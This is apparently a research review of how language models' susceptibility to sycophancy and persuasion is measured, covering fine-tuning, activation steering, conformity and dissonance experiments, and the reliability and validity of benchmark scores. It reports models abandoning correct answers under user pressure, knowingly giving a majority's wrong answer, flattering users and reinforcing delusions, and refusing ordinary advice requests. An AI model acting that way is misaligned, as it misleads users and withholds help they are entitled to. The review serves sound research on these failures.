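The sentence "I think the answer is X" changed 12–52% of the fine-tuned models' correct answers when it came with the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. The information was the same, so evidence can't account for the difference. Continuation doesn't explain it well either, since having the model's own answer in the context should have made that answer more likely. The natural explanation is that fine-tuning teaches models to concede to users who disagree. But this isn't inevitable, since Qwen2.5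 switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers after fine-tuning, fewer than its base model did.

The difference between expressing doubt and naming another answer also explains some of the disagreement about base models. The Llama 3.1 base model kept most of its answers when the user expressed doubt but changed about half when the user named another option. Yang and colleagues, whose rebuttals argued for another answer, found a rate of 59.0% on the same model. This difference doesn't explain why Huang and Cai found that base models also changed their answers under doubt alone. Huang and Cai used moral questions and wrote the model's first answer themselves, which may have made the model less likely to keep it.

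### Evidence from inside the network

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. Yang and colleagues took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion, and completed each one with the option that agreed with the user and with the option that didn't. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction associated with agreement. Adding or subtracting this direction during later runs made all three models they tested more or less sycophantic, so it affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

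Yang and colleagues then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. For all three models, the four datasets that activated it most strongly consisted of example conversations. This agrees with the checkpoint results, but they treat it as suggestive because a dataset can activate a direction without strengthening it.

Yao and colleagues cite two related findings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a sycophancy direction that appears very early in OLMo-3's pretraining and persists in the finished model. Joswin and colleagues (2026) found that the more authoritative the source of a wrong claim, the harder it is to read the correct answer from the network's hidden layers. The second result counts against the idea that a model always works out the right answer and then suppresses it to agree with an expert, although the hidden layers may still contain an answer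 that a probe can't find.

A model's activations can also contain information that its behaviour doesn't yet show. When Huang and Cai also used activations from the OLMo-3 32B base model to predict where the finished models would yield, they eliminated a further 17–18% of the prediction error. They caution that the model may not use the information that can be read from its activations. This work alone is not enough to distinguish between the four accounts, because a model would need some internal representation of the source whether it imitates people, seeks approval or weighs evidence.

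### Recognising a famous experiment

Training text also includes descriptions of conformity experiments and their results, and the possibility that a model is imitating these matters a great deal for testing. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) ran Asch's line task with and without telling the model that it was in a replication of Asch. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but followed it in 83.3% of trials when the prompt did. In some of those replies, it wrote the correct length and then gave the majority's answer anyway. With invented symbols in place of lines, the 83.3% rate fell to 39.2%. Two Llama models rarely or never followed the majority in any condition.

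A general tendency to follow groups would not depend on whether the prompt names Asch. Bose notes that the name may work as an instruction to conform, and a useful further test would give the model the wrong name. Other researchers have found conformity without naming Asch, so models don't always need to recognize the experiment to conform. Still, a test that resembles a well-known experiment can measure what the model knows about that experiment.

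The same model responded more sensibly to anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. The number had no effect on its estimates of known facts but almost completely determined its estimates of invented quantities. Using the number may have been reasonable for the invented quantities, because the model had no other information about them.

### Continuing a pattern or keeping a commitment

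If continuation explains commitment effects, it should make no difference whether an earlier position belongs to the model or to somebody else. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas and told them that someone had previously chosen an answer, which was in fact one the model did not favour. They counted how often the model then preferred that answer to its original one:

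| Model | "Your previous answer" (%) | The user's (%) | Another AI's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 61 |

If the model were simply copying, the three columns would be equal. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, removing only the word "your" cut the rate from 80.6% to 13.3%. The gap between the model's own answer and another AI's was much smaller on the other five models, ranging from 5 points on GPT-5.4 to 27 on Qwen-3.7-Max.

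This rules out the crudest form of continuation for the older models, but it doesn't show that models have a motive to be consistent. A model could also stick to its earlier answer because that answer, if genuine, is good evidence of what it would conclude again, or because transcripts in which one speaker keeps changing sides are unusual.

Wang and Koch also argue that commitments last, because seven of the models kept 26–47% of their adopted positions after an argument for the original answer, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. However, they sent that argument in a separate call that repeated the planted position. The model had no record of having adopted the position, so a commitment can't explain why it persisted. The position also persisted at the same rate whether it had supposedly come from the model, the user or another AI, which is closer to what continuation predicts.

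Repeating an answer can sway a model as much as emotional wording does. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models adopted an answer 15.0% of the time when the user only repeated it, 13.2% when the user added emotion and 12.9% when the user added a fallacious argument. Of the adoptions that lasted to the final turn, 84.0% began right after the first push.

### The dispute over cognitive dissonance

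The most public argument about these explanations concerns cognitive dissonance. In the classic experiment, people write an essay against their own view and afterwards move towards the position they defended. According to the theory, they should move more if they felt free to refuse. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*, published in PNAS, using essays for or against Vladimir Putin.

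In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays favourable to Putin, 50 hostile to him and 50 on an unrelated topic. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four scales. Average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean, were 1.04 after the favourable essays, 0.00 after the unrelated ones and −1.03 after the hostile ones. The second study, with 900 trials, varied the instructions. In half of the prompts, the researchers told GPT-4o which kind of essay to write. In the rest, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful.

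| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hostile | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was ordered to write them and 2.32 when it chose to. Lehr and colleagues accept that having the essay in the context may explain some of the change, but they argue that it can't explain why choice made the change larger. Better essays don't seem to explain the effect of choice either, because it remained after controlling for another model's ratings of essay quality. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self.

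Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times and added a condition in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings still moved toward the essay's position. Nobody can feel dissonance about an essay somebody else wrote, so the basic effect doesn't require dissonance.

Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, however, so their data do not explain the increase from 1.76 to 2.32. They argue instead that small changes of wording often shift a model's output, and that nothing shows this change is special. Lehr's team responded in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data invalidate the critics' evidence. They also denied treating the model as human, noting that they had written that it mimics dissonance and that the results do not indicate sentience.

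The critics have the better case on the main effect. About three-quarters of the shift (1.76 of 2.32) occurred without any choice, and continuation easily explains that part. The choice effect is probably real for these prompts, but 900 replies to one set of instructions are weak evidence about other ways of offering a choice. A good test would use many wordings of both instructions and keep the essay fixed. Lehr and colleagues also stress that their effects are larger than any in people, with a standardised difference of 4.2 between the two chosen essays. That statistic divides the difference by the spread of the ratings, and repeated replies from one model usually vary less than the attitudes of different people, so the comparison exaggerates the model's response.

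*A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant effect of choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* adds that writing the essay did change attitudes. GPT-4o's choice effect therefore fits the textbook account of dissonance better than it fits the human results in this replication. This would be expected if GPT-4o had learned about dissonance from its training text, though Lehr and colleagues did not test whether the model recognised the experiment.

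### What each account implies for a susceptibility score

If the imitation explanation is right, models trained on similar text should have similar susceptibilities, so a score would barely distinguish them. Researchers would also need to use unfamiliar tasks, so that a model can't score highly by reproducing a known result. If approval or fine-tuning matters more, scores can differ meaningfully between developers, but each score applies to one version of a model and may change after further training. The peanut example also shows a practical problem with average scores, since two models with the same average can fail on different questions.

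On the evidence account, a high score may reflect a reasonable response to evidence, so the researcher has to vary the source's reliability and compare the model's response with what that reliability justifies. A single measurement of the lift from an authority cue therefore reflects the information in the prompt as much as the model. This account fits factual claims better than the Wharton requests, where it's hard to see why a handwritten gift would be better evidence of the user's purpose than a photographed one.

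Continuation is the most awkward account for anyone who wants to measure a disposition, because the score then depends on format: whether the suggested answer appears, how often, and in whose turn. A control would mention the same answer without endorsing it, and a separate condition would present the same claim with no speaker. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can also report how far the cue shifts the model toward the suggested answer, comparing cases where the model's original answer had the same lead. If they reported only the flip rate, a developer could improve a model's score just by making it more confident, which would make it harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

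## Reliability: does a model get the same score again?

If a model's response to a persuasion tactic is a characteristic of the model, a second measurement should give a similar score. The second measurement might repeat the same prompt, or change the wording, the simulated user, the judge or the language. It might also test the same model name two months later. Researchers have measured how much the score changes in each case. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, uses such measurements to estimate reliability.

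### The same prompt again

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the software's random draws). An LLM judge labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 replies.

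Across the five seeds, 13–24% of requests changed label at temperature 1, and lowering the temperature to 0 reduced this to 5–12%. The software makes no random draws at temperature 0, so Larsen attributes the remaining changes to the judge and to tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out the calculations.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply had the same label as the majority of the 20 replies in 92.5% of cases. That would be good enough for many purposes, but the unstable cases are concentrated among borderline requests. For 89% of the requests involving copyrighted text, no label covered at least 16 of the 20 replies. None of the 15 self-harm requests were that unstable. Persuasion experiments often select borderline requests on purpose, as the Wharton group did in 2026, so these experiments need more repetitions than a general safety test.

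Setting the temperature to zero and recording one reply can also hide an effect. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that a model that gives way in 20% of runs is still most likely to hold its answer. A single reply at temperature 0 would therefore usually show no effect. They drew 20 replies per question instead.

Few persuasion studies report a null test, which compares two separate samples from one unchanged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends starting with one. Any difference between the two samples is noise, so the test shows how large a difference between two models, or two dates, must be to count as more than noise.

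### Different words for the same thing

Rewording a question can change a model's answer much more than repeating it does. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked models to recommend local businesses and professionals, using several paraphrases of the question. The models never refused the version that asked for a list, but when the subject was doctors or nursing homes, they refused two other versions, which asked for advice or about trust, 64–84% of the time.

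The effects of influence cues also depend on wording, though less so. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more requests when the prompt claimed legal authority, so the cue backfired. The researchers then paraphrased the claims, matching length and style, and tested them on 200 requests. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but its size sometimes changed. When the prompt included a claim to be a lawyer, Llama refused 11 requests with one wording and 12 with the other, while Apertus, another open model, refused 34 with the original wording and 57 with the paraphrase.

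Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, compared the effect of changing the kind of pressure with the effect of rewording it. They asked five models questions about images while a user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a plain statement, as a belief, with conviction, with a claim of authority, or as the view of other people. They then wrote three more versions of each. On a log-odds scale, the spread between the five kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between rewordings of one kind. The plain statement remained the strongest after rewording, but the order of the weaker kinds changed. This gives some support for comparing strong cues with weak ones, but it undermines any fine ranking of principles based on one sentence each. It is also little evidence of whether the five models would keep their order relative to each other.

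### The person on the other side

Many newer tests replace the fixed message with a language model that plays the user and adapts to each reply. This is closer to ordinary use, but every conversation is different. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 contested topics in Brazilian Portuguese. A simulated user asked for the assistant's opinion or argued for a position over five turns. A judge then labelled the last reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or refusing.

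To see how much the simulated user mattered, they repeated 300 of these conversations with eight different models in the role. In the 280 cases with a complete set of verdicts, all eight verdicts matched only 45.4% of the time. At least five matched in 85.0% of cases, and any two matched about 73% of the time on average.

Most of that disagreement doesn't come from the choice of user. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with the same user model, the two verdicts disagreed in 20.9% of cases. Changing the user model added about six percentage points.

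They conclude that a single verdict has an error margin of around 20%, while totals over many topics are much steadier because the errors average out. A rough calculation supports this. If 21% of verdicts change on a rerun, and the changes are independent, these changes alone give a rate based on 114 conversations (38 topics with three user positions each) a standard error of only about three percentage points.

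However, averaging can't remove a difference that is consistent across conversations. In a further test, the simulated user argued against positions that the assistants already held. The assistants abandoned 71.0% of these positions when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, 59.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 58.6% with Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model. Mistral Large 3 gave way in 94% of its conversations with Opus and 61% of those with Haiku, while three other assistants gave way in only 6–27% whichever model played the user. The test could therefore distinguish resistant models from easily swayed ones with any of these users, but a score like 94% depends on both the assistant and the model playing the user.

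### The judge

Scores also depend on the judge. Nogueira and colleagues had four models judge the same 300 conversations, and any two of them agreed on 78–90%. When one judge's instructions were reworded, it gave the same verdict in 92% of cases. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B appeared inconsistent on 27% of requests with one judge and 32% with another.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the uncertainty in an average safety score by source, using 141 responses and three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own. We can't conclude from this that the wording of influence cues matters little, because Messing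 varied what the judges read but kept the tested models' responses the same.

Kaplan, by contrast, found that most of the noise came from the tested model, not the judge. The two studies asked different questions. Kaplan compared a model before and after retraining with the same judge, so if the judge was too lenient, it was too lenient both times and the error cancelled. Messing asked how much the score would change with a different judge. Judge error also partly cancels in a lift, because one judge scores both conditions. It doesn't cancel in a raw compliance rate, so comparing these rates between papers with different judges is risky.

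### Answer format and language

Benchmarks usually tell the model how to format its answer so that software can read it. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in to the objection 19.0 percentage points more often, and Qwen3-4B gave in 7.8 points less often. They had also changed the instruction's wording slightly, and the rise for Qwen2.5-3B was smaller (14.3 points) over all 42 questions it could answer. But the gap between the two models' changes is too large to be chance, so a formatting instruction, which is not a form of persuasion, affected how the models compared.

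Answer format can also change the rankings in a larger group of models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared ten models across three answer formats. Rankings from different formats correlated at .78 to .93 when the user stated an opposing opinion, but at .30 to .63 when the user only disputed the answer. The paper also found that rankings change between kinds of pressure.

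Changing the language of a test has had some of the largest effects on scores. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models the same 100 questions in six languages, then objected to their answers without suggesting others. The table shows how many correct answers the models abandoned on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

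| Language | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51 | 64 | 26 |
| French | 47 | 46 | 24 |
| Russian | 53 | 39 | 16 |
| Spanish | 46 | 30 | 19 |
| Chinese | 48 | 22 | 20 |
| Japanese | 47 | 10 | 23 |

Qwen is the most sycophantic of the three in English and the least in Japanese. It answered fewer questions correctly in Japanese (60%) than in English (70%) but defended its correct answers better, so weaker knowledge doesn't explain the difference. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. All six of its models were more sycophantic in languages with little or no training data, by as much as 29.2 points for Mistral 7B. Because the direction of the difference varies by model, no standard correction would convert an English score into a score for another language.

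### The same name, a different model

Unannounced updates can also change a score. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user drifted into mania or conspiracy theories. They counted negative behaviours in the replies, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and positive ones, such as pushing back. When they tested ChatGPT-5 again two months later, under the same name in OpenAI's API (the interface programs use to reach a model), the balance between negative and positive behaviours had reversed.

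The model's behaviour also depended on how it was accessed. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API, which most researchers use, as on the ChatGPT website, which most people use. These comparisons used only 14 conversations per condition, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

Kirgis and colleagues used a model name ending in "latest", which OpenAI points at whichever version is current. A dated version name should be safer. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that all nine developers in their sample offer versioned names, but only two publish which version each general name currently refers to. None gives outsiders enough information to verify that the model behind the API is the one described in its safety evaluation. Developers can also change the system prompt, the safety filters or the amount of reasoning without changing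 the model itself.

Kaplan's experiments show how much the reasoning setting can change a model's answers. After training on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, Qwen3.5-9B answered like a model trained only on correct advice as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training rose. A susceptibility score should therefore be reported with the date, the exact model version and the settings. Lin notes that evidence of reliability for one version does not carry over to the next.

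### Dividing the variance

These percentages are hard to compare because some count changed labels and others measure changes in a rate. Also, a change that affects every model equally does not alter their ranking. Generalizability theory puts the sources of variation on one scale. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a tutorial on using the theory with language models.

A researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish. In Kishore's example, several models grade language learners' writing, and the scores should distinguish the pieces of writing. In a test of stable susceptibility, the scores should distinguish the models themselves, so real differences between models are the signal.

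The next decision is which conditions to treat as interchangeable. Two polite ways of saying that a professor endorses an answer probably are, so a researcher would want the same result from either. But an objection that names another answer is probably not interchangeable with one that only expresses doubt. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted it by 14 to 50 points, depending on the model and the wording. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measures how much a model's sycophancy varies with whether the user sounds confident, distressed or eager for reassurance. This is a useful measure of sensitivity, but a study of separate persuasion principles would treat those tones as different cues, and the variation between them as a finding rather than error.

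Every model then receives every wording several times. This design allows the researcher to divide the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts:

- Model variance: some models have higher lifts than others, averaged over all wordings.
- Wording variance: some wordings work better than others on every model.
- Model-by-wording variance: a wording works unusually well on some models and unusually badly on others, as the lawyer paraphrase did on Apertus and Llama.
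- Residual variance: results differ between runs of the same wording on the same model.

Wording variance drops out when the aim is to rank models that all received the same wordings, since it raises or lowers all of them together. It does count as error when the actual size of the lift matters, for example in deciding whether a model meets a safety threshold. For ranking, the reliability of a score averaged over m wordings, with r runs of each, is

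reliability = model variance / (model variance + model-by-wording variance / m + residual variance / (m × r))

As an invented example, suppose the model variance is 100, the model-by-wording variance 300 and the residual variance 200, all in squared percentage points of lift. With one wording and 1,000 runs, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 300 + 0.2), or about .25. With the same 1,000 runs split evenly across ten wordings, it is 100 / (100 + 30 + 0.2), or about .77.

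| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .17 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | .25 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | .67 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | .77 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | .94 |

Running more conversations shrinks only the last term of the formula, so reliability cannot exceed .25 with a single wording.

The invented residual variance is low for tests that score each reply as yes or no. If each run is the score of a reply with the cue minus the score of a reply without it, the variance can reach 5,000. The two designs with 1,000 runs would then have reliabilities of .25 and .74, so the conclusion still holds. But the reliability of ten wordings with one run each would fall from .67 to .16, so yes-or-no tests still need some repeated runs.

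The 1,000 runs are still useful if the researcher wants to know only how these models respond to this exact sentence. The model-by-wording variance then counts as signal, and the reliability rises from .25 to 400 / 400.2, or more than .99. But even thousands of conversations with one prompt give a very precise estimate only for that prompt. The Wharton studies have the same limit. They ran 500 or 1,000 conversations per condition but used a single pair of messages per principle, so they can't show how much of a difference between two models comes from the models and how much from those messages.

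A researcher who only repeats the same set-up could easily miss the error that comes from the choice of prompt and grading model. In Kishore's simulated data, repeated runs of a single prompt and model agreed almost perfectly (.91 to .94, where 1 is complete agreement), but reliability was .74 once Kishore counted those choices as sources of error. Running the same set-up five times raised it only to .78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to .88.

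Published studies of susceptibility rarely report these components, but the table from Pokharel and Agrawal allows a rough estimate, with languages in place of wordings. The model variance is about 167, and the remaining variance, which combines the model-by-language interaction with noise, is about 111. A test in one language would then have a reliability of about .60, and the average over all six about .90. The same calculation on their second set of questions, taken from exams, gives .82 for one language. With only three models, however, the 95% interval around the .60 runs from roughly .1 to .99. Narrowing it much would require more models, because adding languages or conversations would have little effect.

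### Unstable items and stable averages

Lin argues that researchers should settle all of these reliability questions before describing a model as deferential or easily flattered. Lin's dual-validity framework, first circulated in 2025, combines psychological testing, which is used to establish what a score means, with experimental design, which is used to establish what caused a difference. Both require reliable scores, because a score that changes with irrelevant details can't be used to identify a characteristic or measure the effect of a cue. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a regularity in a model's output that researchers mistake for a psychological trait. One of Lin's examples is an experiment by Oh and Demberg (2025), who reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

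The framework requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. Someone who uses a model to sort documents needs to show only that it does so accurately and consistently. Claiming that the model has a disposition also requires evidence of construct validity, and claiming that it simulates people requires showing that it matches human data even when the format changes.

Average scores may be stable even when individual answers are not. Nogueira and colleagues make this argument about their verdicts, and most human tests rely on the same principle, since a single questionnaire item is also a poor measure. Some evidence from ordinary benchmarks supports this. Messing tested models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with four wordings of the prompt. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all effects of wording together accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty.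 Kaplan could detect shifts of a few percentage points with 30 questions, each in six paraphrases.

The reply is right about errors that differ from item to item, but not about errors that all the items share. If an experiment attaches one authority sentence to 500 different requests, averaging reduces the influence of any particular request but not the influence of how that sentence is worded. The same problem arises when an experiment uses a single judge, simulated user or language. In Messing's safety and political-opinion examples, the usual standard errors, which ignore these shared choices, were 53–70% too small. Collecting more items made the problem worse because it narrowed the interval without making the estimate more accurate.

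MMLU scores should also be more stable under rewording than persuasion scores, because MMLU questions have right answers, whereas in a persuasion test the wording is what is being tested. A cue's average effect over many requests and wordings could well be stable enough to support a claim about a model, even if the result of a single conversation is not. Geng and colleagues come closest to this design with their 400 phrases, but they tested only five models.

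A steady average can still be wrong. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 16 models' ratings of transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils went on to learn. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, because the models largely made the same mistakes. Their ratings agreed more with one another than with those of trained observers, and keeping only the unanimous ratings worsened the match with pupils' learning.

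## Validity: do different tests of susceptibility agree?

A test can give a model the same score every time and still not measure what its name suggests. If sycophancy is one characteristic of a model, tests that apply different kinds of pressure should rank models in roughly the same order. The best evidence on this comes from Huang and Zhang, who used their instrument, SycoLens, to put the same models under several kinds of pressure, changing one feature of the test at a time.

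### How SycoLens works

Each SycoLens conversation contains a question, one of the model's own earlier answers, and a line from the user followed by a request to answer again. The main question set is 240 short first-person accounts of everyday behaviour, which the model must judge morally wrong or acceptable. In one, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Before building these conversations, Huang and Zhang asked each model every question 21 times to find its usual verdict and how settled that verdict was.

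In three of the lines, the user states the opposite opinion, sounding hesitant, fairly confident or certain. In five others, the user challenges the answer without proposing a different one, by asking whether the model is sure, objecting mildly, objecting with certainty, insulting the answer or insulting the model. In the ninth, the user supports the model's verdict.

The matched control deletes the user's line and keeps everything else, including the request to answer again. For question i, let f(i, line) be the share of replays in which the model changes its verdict after the line, and f(i, control) the share in which it changes with the line deleted. The effect of the line is the average difference over all N questions:

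effect = (1/N) × Σ [f(i, line) − f(i, control)]

This is calculated the same way as a lift, but with changed answers in place of compliance. The subtraction matters because some models change their answers even without pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in up to 26% of replays on long arithmetic problems.

The study covers eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with about 760,000 replays. The researchers added GPT-6 Astra after they had settled on their main tests, so their rankings cover only the other ten. It would have ranked at or near the bottom for every kind of pressure, since it changed its usual verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays.

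### Opinions and objections

Models that gave way to one opposing opinion tended to give way to the others. The three strengths of opinion ranked the ten models in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of .82. The three civil objections also agreed with one another (.88), and the insults ranked the models much as the civil objections did (.75). But opinions and objections ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.01. Four of the models illustrate the difference:

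| Model | Fairly confident opposing opinion (points) | Mild objection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini ranked as the most sycophantic of the ten models on the opinion test, but Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first on the objection test.

The information in the two messages doesn't easily explain this. When only two verdicts are possible, a user who says the answer isn't right implies the opposite verdict about as clearly as a user who states it. The models apparently respond to the form of the disagreement. Huang and Zhang caution that the two kinds of message also differ in how confident the user sounds, so they can't say which feature is responsible.

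The result held in a second round with 80 new questions and a paraphrase of every line. Agreement within each kind of pressure exceeded agreement between the two kinds by .65 (95% interval .44 to .78), compared with .86 in the first round. Results for objections depended more on wording. Two versions of the mild objection agreed at only .61 in how they ranked the models, compared with .93 for two versions of the fairly confident opinion. Claude Sonnet 5's results differed by 20 points between the two mild objections, so its 4.0 in the table is weak evidence of how it responds to mild objections in general.

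The scores were also fairly stable over time. When the researchers sent the same prompts again a month later, 2 of 41 comparisons showed a detectable change, which is what chance alone would produce. The one exception came earlier, when Gemini 3.5 Flash's response to the fairly confident opinion dropped by 29 points on identical prompts, and the researchers had to collect its data again.

I'd be more cautious about the exact correlations.

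The published intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models. With only ten models, if the measured correlation is near zero, the true correlation among models in general could be between about −.6 and .6, and the correlation of .82 could really be as low as about .4. There may therefore be a moderate link between giving way to opinions and giving way to objections, but it is unlikely to be strong enough to justify a single score.

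Even tests that all use a user's opinion do not always agree. Of the ten models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way the most when the user was hesitant (35.6 points) but ranked sixth when the user was certain (10.8 points). Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly gave way more with each increase in the user's confidence.

These results are good evidence for narrow susceptibilities. When models are ranked by how far they give way to a stated opposing opinion, the order stays roughly the same across wordings, questions and a month's delay, which meets most of the definition of a stable susceptibility. Giving way to objections meets it less clearly because wording matters more. The results also count against a general susceptibility to pressure, because the two kinds of pressure produced unrelated rankings even though they came from the same kind of user and concerned the same questions.

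### Questions on which a model is undecided

The effect was much larger when the model's verdict was less settled. Huang and Zhang compared unanimous questions, on which all 21 first answers agreed, with undecided ones, on which at least four went the other way. The fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on the undecided questions, and the mild objection about 37 points larger. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion's effect was 91.7 points on its ten undecided questions and 17.5 points on its unanimous ones. Unanimous questions were so numerous that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

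An average score therefore depends on how many of the test's questions the model is undecided about. Suppose two models both shift by 80 points on undecided questions and by 10 on settled ones. If one is undecided about 5% of the questions and the other about 30%, their average effects are 13.5 and 31 points, although they respond to pressure in exactly the same way. Giving both models the same questions doesn't solve this, because models are undecided about different questions. In SycoLens, the undecided questions of any two models overlapped only weakly.

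A larger effect near the point of indecision is partly what arithmetic would predict, for the same reason that borderline requests produced large lifts in the Wharton experiments. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose searching for the questions on which each model passes about half the time, since these reveal the most about where it stands. Their method puts questions and models on a common scale using the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing:

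probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This deals with floor and ceiling effects, because a model that passes everything gets harder questions. Wang and colleagues measure four abilities this way, including resistance to sycophancy over several turns. But a single ability score assumes that all the questions rank the models in much the same way, and the SycoLens rankings suggest that this assumption fails if a scale mixes opinions with objections.

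### The answer already in the conversation

Many experimenters write the model's first answer themselves to control what the user disputes, but SycoLens shows that this can distort the result. Replacing the model's answer with another of its own answers with the same verdict made almost no difference, and the two versions ranked the models alike (.95). Replacing it with an answer that gave the model's less usual verdict made a large difference. When the user then stated the model's usual verdict as a fairly confident opinion, nine of the ten models switched to it 33 to 77 points more often than in the control. The increase was nearly the same whichever line of pressure the user added, so most of this movement looks like a return to the model's own view rather than deference to the user.

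The measured effect of pressure also depends on how much text the planted answer contains. When the planted answer was only a verdict, and one the model gives less often, models often switched back to their usual verdict even in the control. They did so less often when the planted answer included a rationale. Under pressure, they switched about as often with the rationale as without it, so the measured effect rose almost entirely because the control rate fell. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 60% of answers change under pressure and the control rate falls from 40% to 30%, the effect rises from 20 to 30 points even though the model behaves the same under pressure.

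When the planted answer was on the model's usual side, a rationale reduced the effect of the opposing opinion by only 3 points on average, or 6 points among the five models with room for a reduction. Much of that protection came from the rationale's length and form, since filler of the same length that claimed careful deliberation but gave no argument worked nearly as well.

### Yes-or-no questions and arithmetic

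When the model had to answer yes or no, the correlation between susceptibility to opinions and susceptibility to objections rose from about zero to .65. This is weak evidence of a general trait, because pressure also made many models more inclined to answer "no" whatever the question, and that shared tendency makes two tests agree even if they otherwise measure different things. The correlation was .34 when Huang and Zhang counted only the version of the question in which changing the verdict meant answering "yes". Their preferred format, a free reply that ends with a verdict, avoids this problem.

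They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, which have right answers. The model had to track two counters through many rounds and say whether one ended above or below a certain number. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way to the opposing opinion on almost all of them, by around 70 points. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had given way readily on moral questions, barely changed their answers. On the questions where they were undecided, the opinion's effect was 61 and 65 points smaller than on the moral ones. So even a narrow susceptibility to opposing opinions didn't carry over reliably from one task to another.

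Checking replies against the correct answers also showed that models can change their answers in quite different ways. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. Its replies contained visible working 15% of the time in the control and 70–91% of the time under four of the six civil lines, and 85–94% of those replies ended with the correct answer. After the opposing opinion, it was 51 points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 17 points more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one, and mostly did so without visible working.

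Huang and Zhang therefore recommend reporting a profile that lists the kind of pressure, the answer format, the control, the effect on undecided questions and, where possible, whether answers moved towards the truth. Sinha's multiple-choice benchmark, *SycoBench-600*, similarly tests doubt, claimed authority and explicit wrong suggestions separately, and measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while rejecting incorrect ones.

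### Tests that share a name

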